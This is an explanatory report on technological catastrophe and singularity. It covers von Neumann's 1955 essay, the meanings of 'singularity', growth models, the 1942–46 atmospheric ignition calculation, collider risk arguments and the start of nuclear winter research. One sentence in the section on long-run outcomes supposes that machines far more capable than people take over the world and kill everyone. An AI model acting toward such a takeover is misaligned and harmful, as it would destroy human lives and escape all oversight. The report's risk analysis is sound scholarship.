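# Technological catastrophe and singularity as possible long-run outcomes of advancing technology

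## What the terms mean and which long-run outcomes are in question

A technological catastrophe is harm from a technology or its use that ranges from the death of a large share of humanity to extinction. A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so great that human affairs as we know them could not continue. Since the 1950s, some physicists, mathematicians, biologists, economists and philosophers have argued that advancing technology could bring about one or both. Their arguments vary greatly in quality, from calculations that others can check to curves drawn through a handful of dates.

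The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early computers and the hydrogen bomb and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and he does not record which of the two men chose the word.

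Both men knew the technical meaning of "essential singularity". In complex analysis, a function has a pole at a point where its size grows to infinity. It has an essential singularity at a point where it has no limit, finite or infinite, and comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any distance of the point. We can't tell whether Ulam had this in mind or only wanted a weighty adjective. The technical meaning would suit the remark, though, which leaves entirely open what comes afterwards.

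### Von Neumann's crisis of 1955

Von Neumann (1955) had himself published a longer and more careful statement in *Fortune* magazine three years before the obituary. The essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, starts from the claim that the setting of technological progress had become "both undersized and underorganized".

Von Neumann argued that industrial progress had always meant cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. In his account, people mostly used faster machinery to do larger things in the same time rather than to finish sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of politics and business. Firms, armies and states therefore came to cover more ground. From the middle of the eighteenth century until the early twentieth there was room to expand, and expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. Then the areas in which firms, armies and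 states operated began to approach the size of the earth. Von Neumann thought that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

John von Neumann saw nuclear weapons as an extreme case of a danger that technology poses in general. He expected people to control the climate deliberately within a few decades, and he thought this would entangle the affairs of nations more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had. Even the most benign climate scheme would depend on knowledge that could also be used for climatic warfare. He therefore located the danger in technological power as such, and argued that the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilize.

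Von Neumann called banning dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that the parts of science and technology are so interdependent that, in the long run, stopping any one of them would require ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to separate. Governments had tried to separate them through military secrecy, and he estimated that this worked for perhaps five years, far less time than a ban would need to last. Every state would have a reason to cheat, since a forbidden technique might win a war, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. But an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology so dangerous. He thought the most important obstacle was cultural, because industrial civilization would not accept such a restraint unless the disasters it was meant to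 prevent had already happened.

These are arguments against a permanent ban. They apply much less to a pause of a few years, and he himself conceded that a gain of a few years can matter in military secrecy.

He thought that ending war as an instrument of policy would be much better than prohibition, but he doubted that fear of war would be enough to achieve this, because the revulsion after 1918 had not outlasted a serious crisis twenty years later. He therefore looked to new political forms, which he did not describe, and to "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and named only the qualities people would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence. He also wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end.

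Von Neumann thought energy might become free within a few decades, but it did not, and nobody can yet control the climate at will. 1980, the year he looked ahead to, passed without a nuclear war, though he had declined to predict one. According to Ulam, von Neumann also thought after 1945 that an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely. He was wrong, and Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of historical events, perhaps because he applied game theory too formally. This mistake counts against his sense of timing, but less against his argument about the size of the earth, which sets no date for an end. The lack of a date is also a weakness, because a prediction of a crisis that may end at any time and in any way is very hard to refute.

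### Four senses of "singularity"

Later writers used Ulam's word to mean different things. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, and many authors use several of them at once. Four of the nine are relevant to this report.

In the narrowest sense, a singularity is an infinite value in an equation. Some growth equations reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The 1960 equation for world population, for example, reaches infinity in November 2026. Sandberg found few authors, if any, who believe in literally infinite progress. He compares such equations with theories of gravity, in which infinities mark where the theory stops applying. The infinity shows that the equation must fail by that date, but not what happens instead.

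Other writers, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, use "singularity" to mean accelerating change. Kurzweil argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that Kurzweil draws his trends from fast-moving fields such as computing. The world economy, which includes both fast and slow fields, doubles only about every 20 years.

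A third group means an intelligence explosion, in which progress in machine intelligence accelerates rapidly because machines do the research that improves them. The statistician I. J. Good described this in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from the same condition, AI systems that can design and build more capable AI systems.

The fourth sense is a limit to prediction, which goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) identifies the essential change as the arrival of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. If such minds shape events, people today may be unable to foresee the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave the strong version of this claim on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), where he wrote that to know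 where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one must play as well as Deep Blue. However, a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict quite safely who will win, so the example does not show that outcomes are unpredictable.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the bold forms of these ideas conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that progress will stay on a smooth curve. If smarter machines take over the research, progress should leave that curve. And if nobody can foresee what such machines will do, the forecast has no basis. The weaker forms are reasonably compatible. They hold that technology speeds up its own development, that greater intelligence would speed it up further, and that the result would be strange. Much confusion comes from defending the weaker claims and then drawing conclusions that only a bold one would support.

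None of the four senses implies that the outcome is good or bad. When a growth equation fails, the growth it described may level off gently or collapse. Sandberg reports that Meyer and Vallee, who fitted such curves to many technologies in 1975, expected either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. Acceleration concerns only the speed of change, and an intelligence explosion is a growth in ability, which can serve any aim. If there is a limit to prediction, no one can be confident that what lies beyond it will be good or bad. Only one item on Sandberg's longer list includes a crisis in its definition. This is the "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes, though the definition doesn't specify what follows.

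### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument over singularities depends on whether technology grows exponentially or hyperbolically. In exponential growth, the percentage rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time, as with money at fixed interest. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows an invented quantity that starts at 1 and takes 20 years to double for the first time in both cases. In the hyperbolic case, the percentage rate is proportional to the quantity's size.

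| Size reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 8 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| 16 | 20 | 80 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 20 | 100 | 1.25 | 38.75 |
| infinite | – | never | – | 40 |

Each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before. The sum 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on converges to 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. The exponential quantity reaches 4 in the same time.

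In the general form that Sandberg reviews, knowledge X grows at the rate *g*·X^φ, where *g* is a constant. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite forever, but if φ is slightly larger than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. (The table uses φ = 2.) The dispute is therefore about whether existing knowledge makes new knowledge more than proportionally easier to produce. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil thought a value of φ above 1 was difficult to justify in theory. Accordingly, his date of 2045 is when he expects machines to have become overwhelmingly capable, and no quantity in his equations becomes infinite then.

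Long-run economic growth may be neither purely exponential nor purely hyperbolic. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarizes, found that a sequence of exponential stretches fits estimates of world output over two million years better than a hyperbola does. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The 6.3-year figure is a parameter of the fitted model and is much shorter than the doubling time of about 20 years that Bostrom gives for the actual world economy. Such a sequence looks hyperbolic over long timescales, but output never becomes infinite. It suggests that growth could jump to a faster rate again.

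### Where civilization could end up

Growth curves describe the path toward a long-run outcome, and Bostrom sorted the possible outcomes for humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

Extinction, in Bostrom's sense, means that humans die out and leave nothing in their place. Recurrent collapse means that civilization falls and recovers indefinitely. Its cause must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that know about earlier collapses, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. A plateau means that technology levels off, either near its present state or somewhat above it. Bostrom finds a plateau near the present level implausible because several long trends would have to stop just now; at the growth rate of the preceding half century, the world of 2100 would be almost 50 times richer than that of 2007. For technology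 to level off at a higher plateau, either every route to radical change must run into some barrier, or humanity must give up further development everywhere and permanently, which faces the same objection von Neumann made to bans.

Posthumanity is a condition in which at least one basic feature of human life has changed beyond recognition. Bostrom's examples include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and near-complete control by most people over their sensory input. He admits that the thresholds are arbitrary. Civilization could reach posthumanity gradually, over many centuries, or abruptly. The singularity hypothesis is his name for the abrupt case, so a singularity is a fast route to one of the four long-run outcomes.

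Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, classify the outcomes a little differently, as status quo trajectories, catastrophe trajectories, technological transformation, and astronomical trajectories, in which civilization spreads beyond the earth. They also conclude that the status quo is unlikely to last, if only because the sun will make the earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Their agreement with Bostrom is only modest confirmation, since two of the fourteen authors worked at the same Oxford institute as he did. Much of the case also depends on very long timescales. Bostrom notes that the chance of having gone extinct can only grow as the centuries pass, as can the chance of having reached a posthuman condition at some point, while a plateau or a cycle of collapses has to continue through every century. This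 reasoning is sound over a million years, provided that the chance of a break does not fall too quickly, but it helps little in predicting the next hundred.

Catastrophe does not match any one of Bostrom's families of outcomes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. On a natural reading, this includes a plateau on which a surveillance state froze human development forever. A war that killed most people and destroyed global civilization might not qualify, if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom thought they probably could, because he found it hard to imagine a collapse that humans survive but can never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues are less confident. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and survivors would lack the easily reached coal, oil and ores that were available then. But they would have rivers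 for power, scrap metal in the ruins, and the knowledge that industry is possible. Baum and colleagues tentatively put the chances of recovering industry and of never recovering it in the same range, which would make an "ordinary" global collapse considerably more serious than Bostrom supposed.

A singularity and a catastrophe can also be the same event. Machines far more capable than people might take over the world and kill everyone in the process. Or one may follow the other. Baum and colleagues sketch paths on which civilization collapses, slowly regains agriculture and industry, and then undergoes a technological transformation. The order can matter a great deal, because an early catastrophe may prevent a transformation, while a transformation that comes first may provide the means to avoid catastrophe. Baum and colleagues add that a transformation could make life worse than no life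 at all, for example if a small group used new powers to enslave everyone else.

Some cases cannot be clearly classified, such as humans gradually giving way to artificial minds they created. Bostrom defines existential disaster by the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be one, and he discusses transformed successors under posthumanity. Baum and colleagues likewise count engineered successors as part of human civilization. Many people would call the same event extinction. Forecasts cannot resolve this disagreement because it is about what is worth preserving.

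### Deep uncertainty and three claims

Deep uncertainty is a state in which informed people disagree about both the right model of a process and the probabilities of its outcomes. Roulette is not deeply uncertain, because although nobody knows the next number, everyone accepts the same account of the wheel and the same odds. The long-run effects of technology are deeply uncertain, because people model them in different ways. Von Neumann reasoned from geography, Kurzweil from trends in computing, and Good from the abilities of a hypothetical machine.

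The probability estimates that Bostrom collected are similarly inconsistent. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity will fail to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, partly because of the "Doomsday argument", a disputed inference from one's own place in the order of all human births. Bostrom reads the astronomer Martin Rees as giving humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that an estimate below 25 percent for existential disaster, with no time limit, would be misguided. These figures concern different events over different periods and do not come from a common model. They also come from people who chose to write about the danger. Bostrom concedes that this could make the threat look greater than it is, since people who think it small may seldom write books about it.

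People can be deeply uncertain about the long-run future and still predict some of it. Bostrom observes that a traveller's position an hour into a journey may be hard to guess, while her arrival after five hours is easy to predict. He suspects that technology is similar. If research continues, people will probably acquire most of the important capabilities that physics allows, whichever projects they fund first. How they will use those capabilities is much harder to foresee, because it depends on the order in which they arrive, on laws and institutions, and on luck. Biotechnology, for example, might yield a highly contagious and lethal pathogen as well as the vaccine against it. This is largely why a person can take both catastrophe and radical transformation seriously without knowing which to expect.

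Three claims recur in this literature, all already present in the 1955 essay. The first is that a technological catastrophe or a singularity is a plausible result of continued progress. Supporting this claim requires a mechanism that holds up when checked, not just a rising curve. The second is that nobody knows which of these outcomes would occur. A reliable model or a record of accurate forecasts on such questions would refute it.

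The third claim is that people should discuss such outcomes before they arrive. Von Neumann urged his readers to think past immediate problems to those of later decades, but warned that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, in a paper on nanotechnology that Bostrom criticizes, concluded that preparation requires institutions healthy enough to learn and adapt, not accurate prediction. Bostrom replied that knowing which institutions will prove healthy itself requires some prediction, and that people can avoid some traps only if they see them in advance. Because a society can adapt only if it survives its mistakes, the case for early discussion is strongest when the risk is extinction, provided that participants can tell real dangers from imaginary ones.

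## Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere? The calculation of 1942 to 1946

Heavy nuclei such as uranium release energy when they split, which is how a fission bomb works. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they repel each other electrically, so they fuse only in very violent collisions, which in practice require enormous temperatures. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei are light enough to release energy by fusing. In 1942, three years before anyone exploded a nuclear weapon, physicists in the American bomb project asked whether the heat of a fission bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the earth. They correctly concluded that it could not. This danger had a definite mechanism that a few people could work through on paper, unlike von Neumann's crisis of 1955, which had no date or equation.

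### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who later became the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, asked at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the small group that met there in July included Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the sun, and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already hoping to use a fission bomb to ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, so it was natural to ask what the same heat would do to the air.

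Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed and took the matter to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

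Accounts of Oppenheimer's visit to Compton differ. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Oppenheimer travelled from Berkeley in the summer of 1942 and talked with Compton at a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and gives Los Alamos as the starting point. The earlier date fits better, because Bethe remembered the visit as a direct result of the Berkeley discussion. Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had wanted further experiments. According to Bethe, Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations that settled the question for the others.

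Accounts differ on how sure physicists were, before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe insisted that the matter had been "absolutely clear" beforehand. Teller had given the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and later writings refer to a report that the two of them produced in 1943. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the theorists could call ignition extremely improbable but had no experiment to exclude it. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb had no chance of igniting the air, but conceded that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He had a motive for saying so, since a larger risk in the past made the hydrogen bomb look safer by comparison.

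At Trinity, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that he never thought about this during the test, because he was worried that the bomb's initiator would fail. James Conant, a chemist who helped to oversee the project, had expected a brief flash. When the light seemed to fill the sky for seconds, he first thought that the air had ignited.

### Gains, losses and the safety factor

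In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). It rests on the principle that a nuclear burn, like any fire, can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from the reaction than it loses to its surroundings.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" first estimates how much energy fusion would release. When two nuclei of ordinary nitrogen fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Other outcomes release less, but the paper credits every reaction with the full 17.7 MeV. It also needed a figure for how often colliding nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The cross section had to be guessed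 because there were no measurements, so the paper used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres), as if every pair that touched would fuse. One version of the calculation kept the cross section at 2 barns at all energies, while another reduced it for slower collisions, in which the nuclei have to tunnel through their mutual repulsion. The paper also considered hydrogen, because a bomb over the ocean would throw up clouds of steam, and found that hydrogen's reactions with nitrogen could not add much energy.

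The hot region loses energy mainly through its electrons. At these temperatures, the atoms have separated into bare nuclei and free electrons. Fast nuclei from the reaction share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron emits X-rays, called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region for good. The calculation gave the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it, and from that a rate of loss to compare with the rate of gain.

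They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the hot air cools and the burn dies out. At lower temperatures, losses are thousands of times greater than gains, according to the forum essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*. As the temperature rises, more nuclei overcome their repulsion and the factor falls. The physicists found it "disquieting", as Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, that the factor drops to about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV. Nuclear physicists often state temperature as an energy, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.

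Most of the safety came from outside the margin of 1.6, which sounds alarmingly thin when life on earth is at stake. For one thing, the authors deliberately exaggerated the gains wherever knowledge was uncertain. The forum essay reports that, by modern measurements, the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn. Halving the assumed cross section would by itself double the safety factor.

Reaching 10 MeV was a much larger obstacle. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose its energy before the reaction could sustain itself. To heat a ball of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have had to fission well over a thousand tonnes of material completely, and the authors thought that at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The essay puts the Trinity bomb short by a factor of about a hundred million.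 Even if a large enough ball were heated, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on the way out and carry off additional energy. This process, inverse Compton scattering, cools a large fireball faster than bremsstrahlung alone.

The summary at the front of LA-602 accordingly calls a chain reaction in air impossible. The last page, however, allows for a distant chance that a more complicated mode of burning might sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, it adds, might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. LA-602 concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation.

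In 1952 a new cyclotron began operating at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Alexander Zucker and others used it to measure how nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed, and that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), and again the atmosphere did not ignite. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory examined what conditions ignition would require. They found that an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium could burn if set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the Soviet one.

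### Three in a million

The figure usually quoted with this story, three in a million, comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to the passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculation came out "slightly less". The figure was therefore the limit of what he would accept, but it has circulated as the scientists' estimate of the danger since Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. In a note to the Bethe interview, Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

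It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability, and LA-602 does not contain one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates, and converting it into odds would require a judgment of how wrong those rates might be. Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the remarks she attributes to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton may still have named such a limit, but Buck's article is poor evidence that he did.

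Retellings also tend to get the order of events wrong by treating LA-602 as the calculation that cleared the Trinity test. The Nautilus article, for example, describes it straight after Bethe's first objections and gives no date. Wiescher and Langanke place it in the year after Trinity. Sources disagree about the month (IF PAN, a Polish physics institute, lists it under April 1946), but every date they give is later than the test. The physicists had other calculations in July 1945, but as far as the public record goes, they did not yet have LA-602, which laid out its worst-case assumptions for others to check.

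Secrecy probably helped the legend spread, since LA-602 stayed classified until the 1970s. Before the underwater bomb test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He worried less about the ocean exploding than about the public one day discovering flimsy reasoning and turning against science altogether. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* responds to an OpenAI researcher who repeated the legend in a plea about the risks of an AI arms race, writing that the Manhattan Project tested its bomb while thinking it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere. The worry was about nitrogen, and the theorists had rejected it before the test.

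### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

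The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium. In the reaction that such a bomb relies on, a neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus and produces helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which then fuses readily with the deuterium (*Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles*, 2024). The fuel also contained the more common isotope lithium-7, which the designers had treated as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, producing helium, more tritium and a free neutron that can cause further reactions. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 contributed most of the energy.

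The same community of physicists had thus made a large error in a related calculation eight years after LA-602, with better data and with lives at stake. Suppose LA-602 had made an error of similar size, and the true energy gains were two to four times its figure. The safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen below 1, and air at 10 MeV would have burned. But the bomb fell short of heating enough air by a factor of a hundred million, and an error of that size would not have come close to closing the gap. So the world was safe in 1945 mostly because the bomb was small compared with the volume of air it had to heat.

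The two calculations also had different aims. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, and omitting a reaction directly skews such an estimate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the danger, and their exaggerated figures left room for many ordinary mistakes. But Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction cannot ignite the air, but the weapons tests nearly doubled the share of radiocarbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. Exaggerating the dangers one has listed does not protect against one that was left out, such as the possible effect of smoke from burning cities on the climate, which nobody at Los Alamos had yet considered.

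### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo to argue that when experts calculate a very small probability of disaster, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the theory well enough but left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the rock. An arithmetic failure led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

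The chance that an argument is itself wrong is called model uncertainty in this report, and it includes all three kinds of failure. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. This is the only term that a safety calculation normally supplies.

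Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but careful arguments of this type have a serious flaw one time in a thousand. If this argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. If the report had put the risk at one in ten, the same correction would have made practically no difference.

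The formula also clarifies the dispute between Bethe and his critics. Calling ignition "simply impossible" sets the first term to zero and leaves any remaining risk in the second. Bethe was right that the nitrogen in the air would not ignite. But the people deciding about the test in 1945 had to judge how far to trust an argument that no experiment had yet checked, and they could reasonably have had some small doubt that ignition was impossible.

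Ord and colleagues draw on retractions in the biomedical literature to support a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. One study they cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They concede that physics may be less prone to error, but many flawed papers are also never retracted, so the retraction rate could overstate or understate the chance of a flaw in a physics calculation.

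When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, doubt about the argument can appreciably raise the estimate but not lower it, because there is almost no room below it. Doubt could move an estimate in the middle of the range either way. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. I think this answer works for pencils, but deciding which mechanisms are plausible takes a good deal of judgment in cases between pencils and the fusing of nitrogen, which was clearly a plausible mechanism in 1942.

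### Colliders and cosmic rays

Ord and colleagues wrote about two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that collisions there might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the earth. Others worried about a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. A third fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

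Physicists replied that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Moon and the earth's atmosphere, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. This argument is attractive because its evidence holds even if the theory of strange matter or black holes is wrong. The official history of Los Alamos had made a rougher argument of the same kind in 1947, when it cited the general stability of matter in the universe as evidence that the air would not ignite.

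The cosmic-ray argument needs repair, though, because debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon moves at great speed and might pass through harmlessly, while a head-on collision in an accelerator can leave debris almost at rest. In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. From the observed number of stellar explosions, Dar and his colleagues derived a risk below two in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also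 examined these bounds critically, but he notes that the Brookhaven reviewers relied on theoretical arguments as well.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so they would see the earth intact whether such disasters were rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the machine was still safe despite the flaw in the argument.

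In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a layered argument that tiny black holes from the LHC would not destroy the earth. First, several physical theories predict that such holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar charged holes that matter could stop. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the earth than it will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Human existence doesn't depend on those stars, so their survival is better evidence than the earth's. Each layer matters only if the previous one fails, which is about the best response to model uncertainty that anyone has found.

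Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability of disaster. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that the chance of an error in such a number is far greater than the number itself. Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but didn't want it to settle the question. They reasoned that destroying the earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume it was.

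That last number, the chance of disaster when a safety argument is flawed, is the weak point of the method. Retractions give a rough idea of how often arguments fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a failed safety argument hides a real disaster. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found did not, and neither did the omission of a reaction from LA-602, but the omission of a reaction from the Castle Bravo calculation led to a man's death. These few cases can justify a second, independent check before an experiment that might put the whole earth at risk, but they are not enough to determine whether the remaining risk is one in a million or one in a trillion.

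## Nuclear winter: a danger found after the weapons were built

The Los Alamos physicists had not considered the smoke from burning cities. Paul Crutzen and John Birks made the first real estimate of its effect on the climate in 1982, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The effect they found soon became known as "nuclear winter". Fires started by nuclear weapons send soot high into the atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for weeks to years and cools the ground, even in countries that were not bombed.

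### The calculations of 1982 and 1983

People knew from the burning of Hiroshima in 1945 that nuclear weapons start fires. A few studies in the mid-1960s mentioned that smoke from a nuclear war might disturb the climate, but none estimated the size of the effect. Researchers paid more attention to dust. Past volcanic eruptions, which also threw up dust, suggested that a large war would cool the northern hemisphere by about 1°C, which seemed minor compared with blast and fallout. Hundreds of open-air test explosions did not reveal the danger from smoke, because governments held them over deserts, atolls and tundra, where there were no cities to burn.

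Crutzen was a Dutch atmospheric chemist who had helped show that aircraft exhaust could destroy ozone. In 1981 he began studying how bombs would affect the climate, according to a history by the American Institute of Physics. He and Birks published their estimate in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. One of their scenarios was a war in June 1985 in which the superpowers exploded 14,741 warheads with a total yield of about 5,750 megatons, just under half of what they would then own. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, Crutzen and Birks estimated that wildfires burning for two months would spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half of the northern hemisphere and cut summer noon sunlight at the ground by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not calculate how cold it would get.

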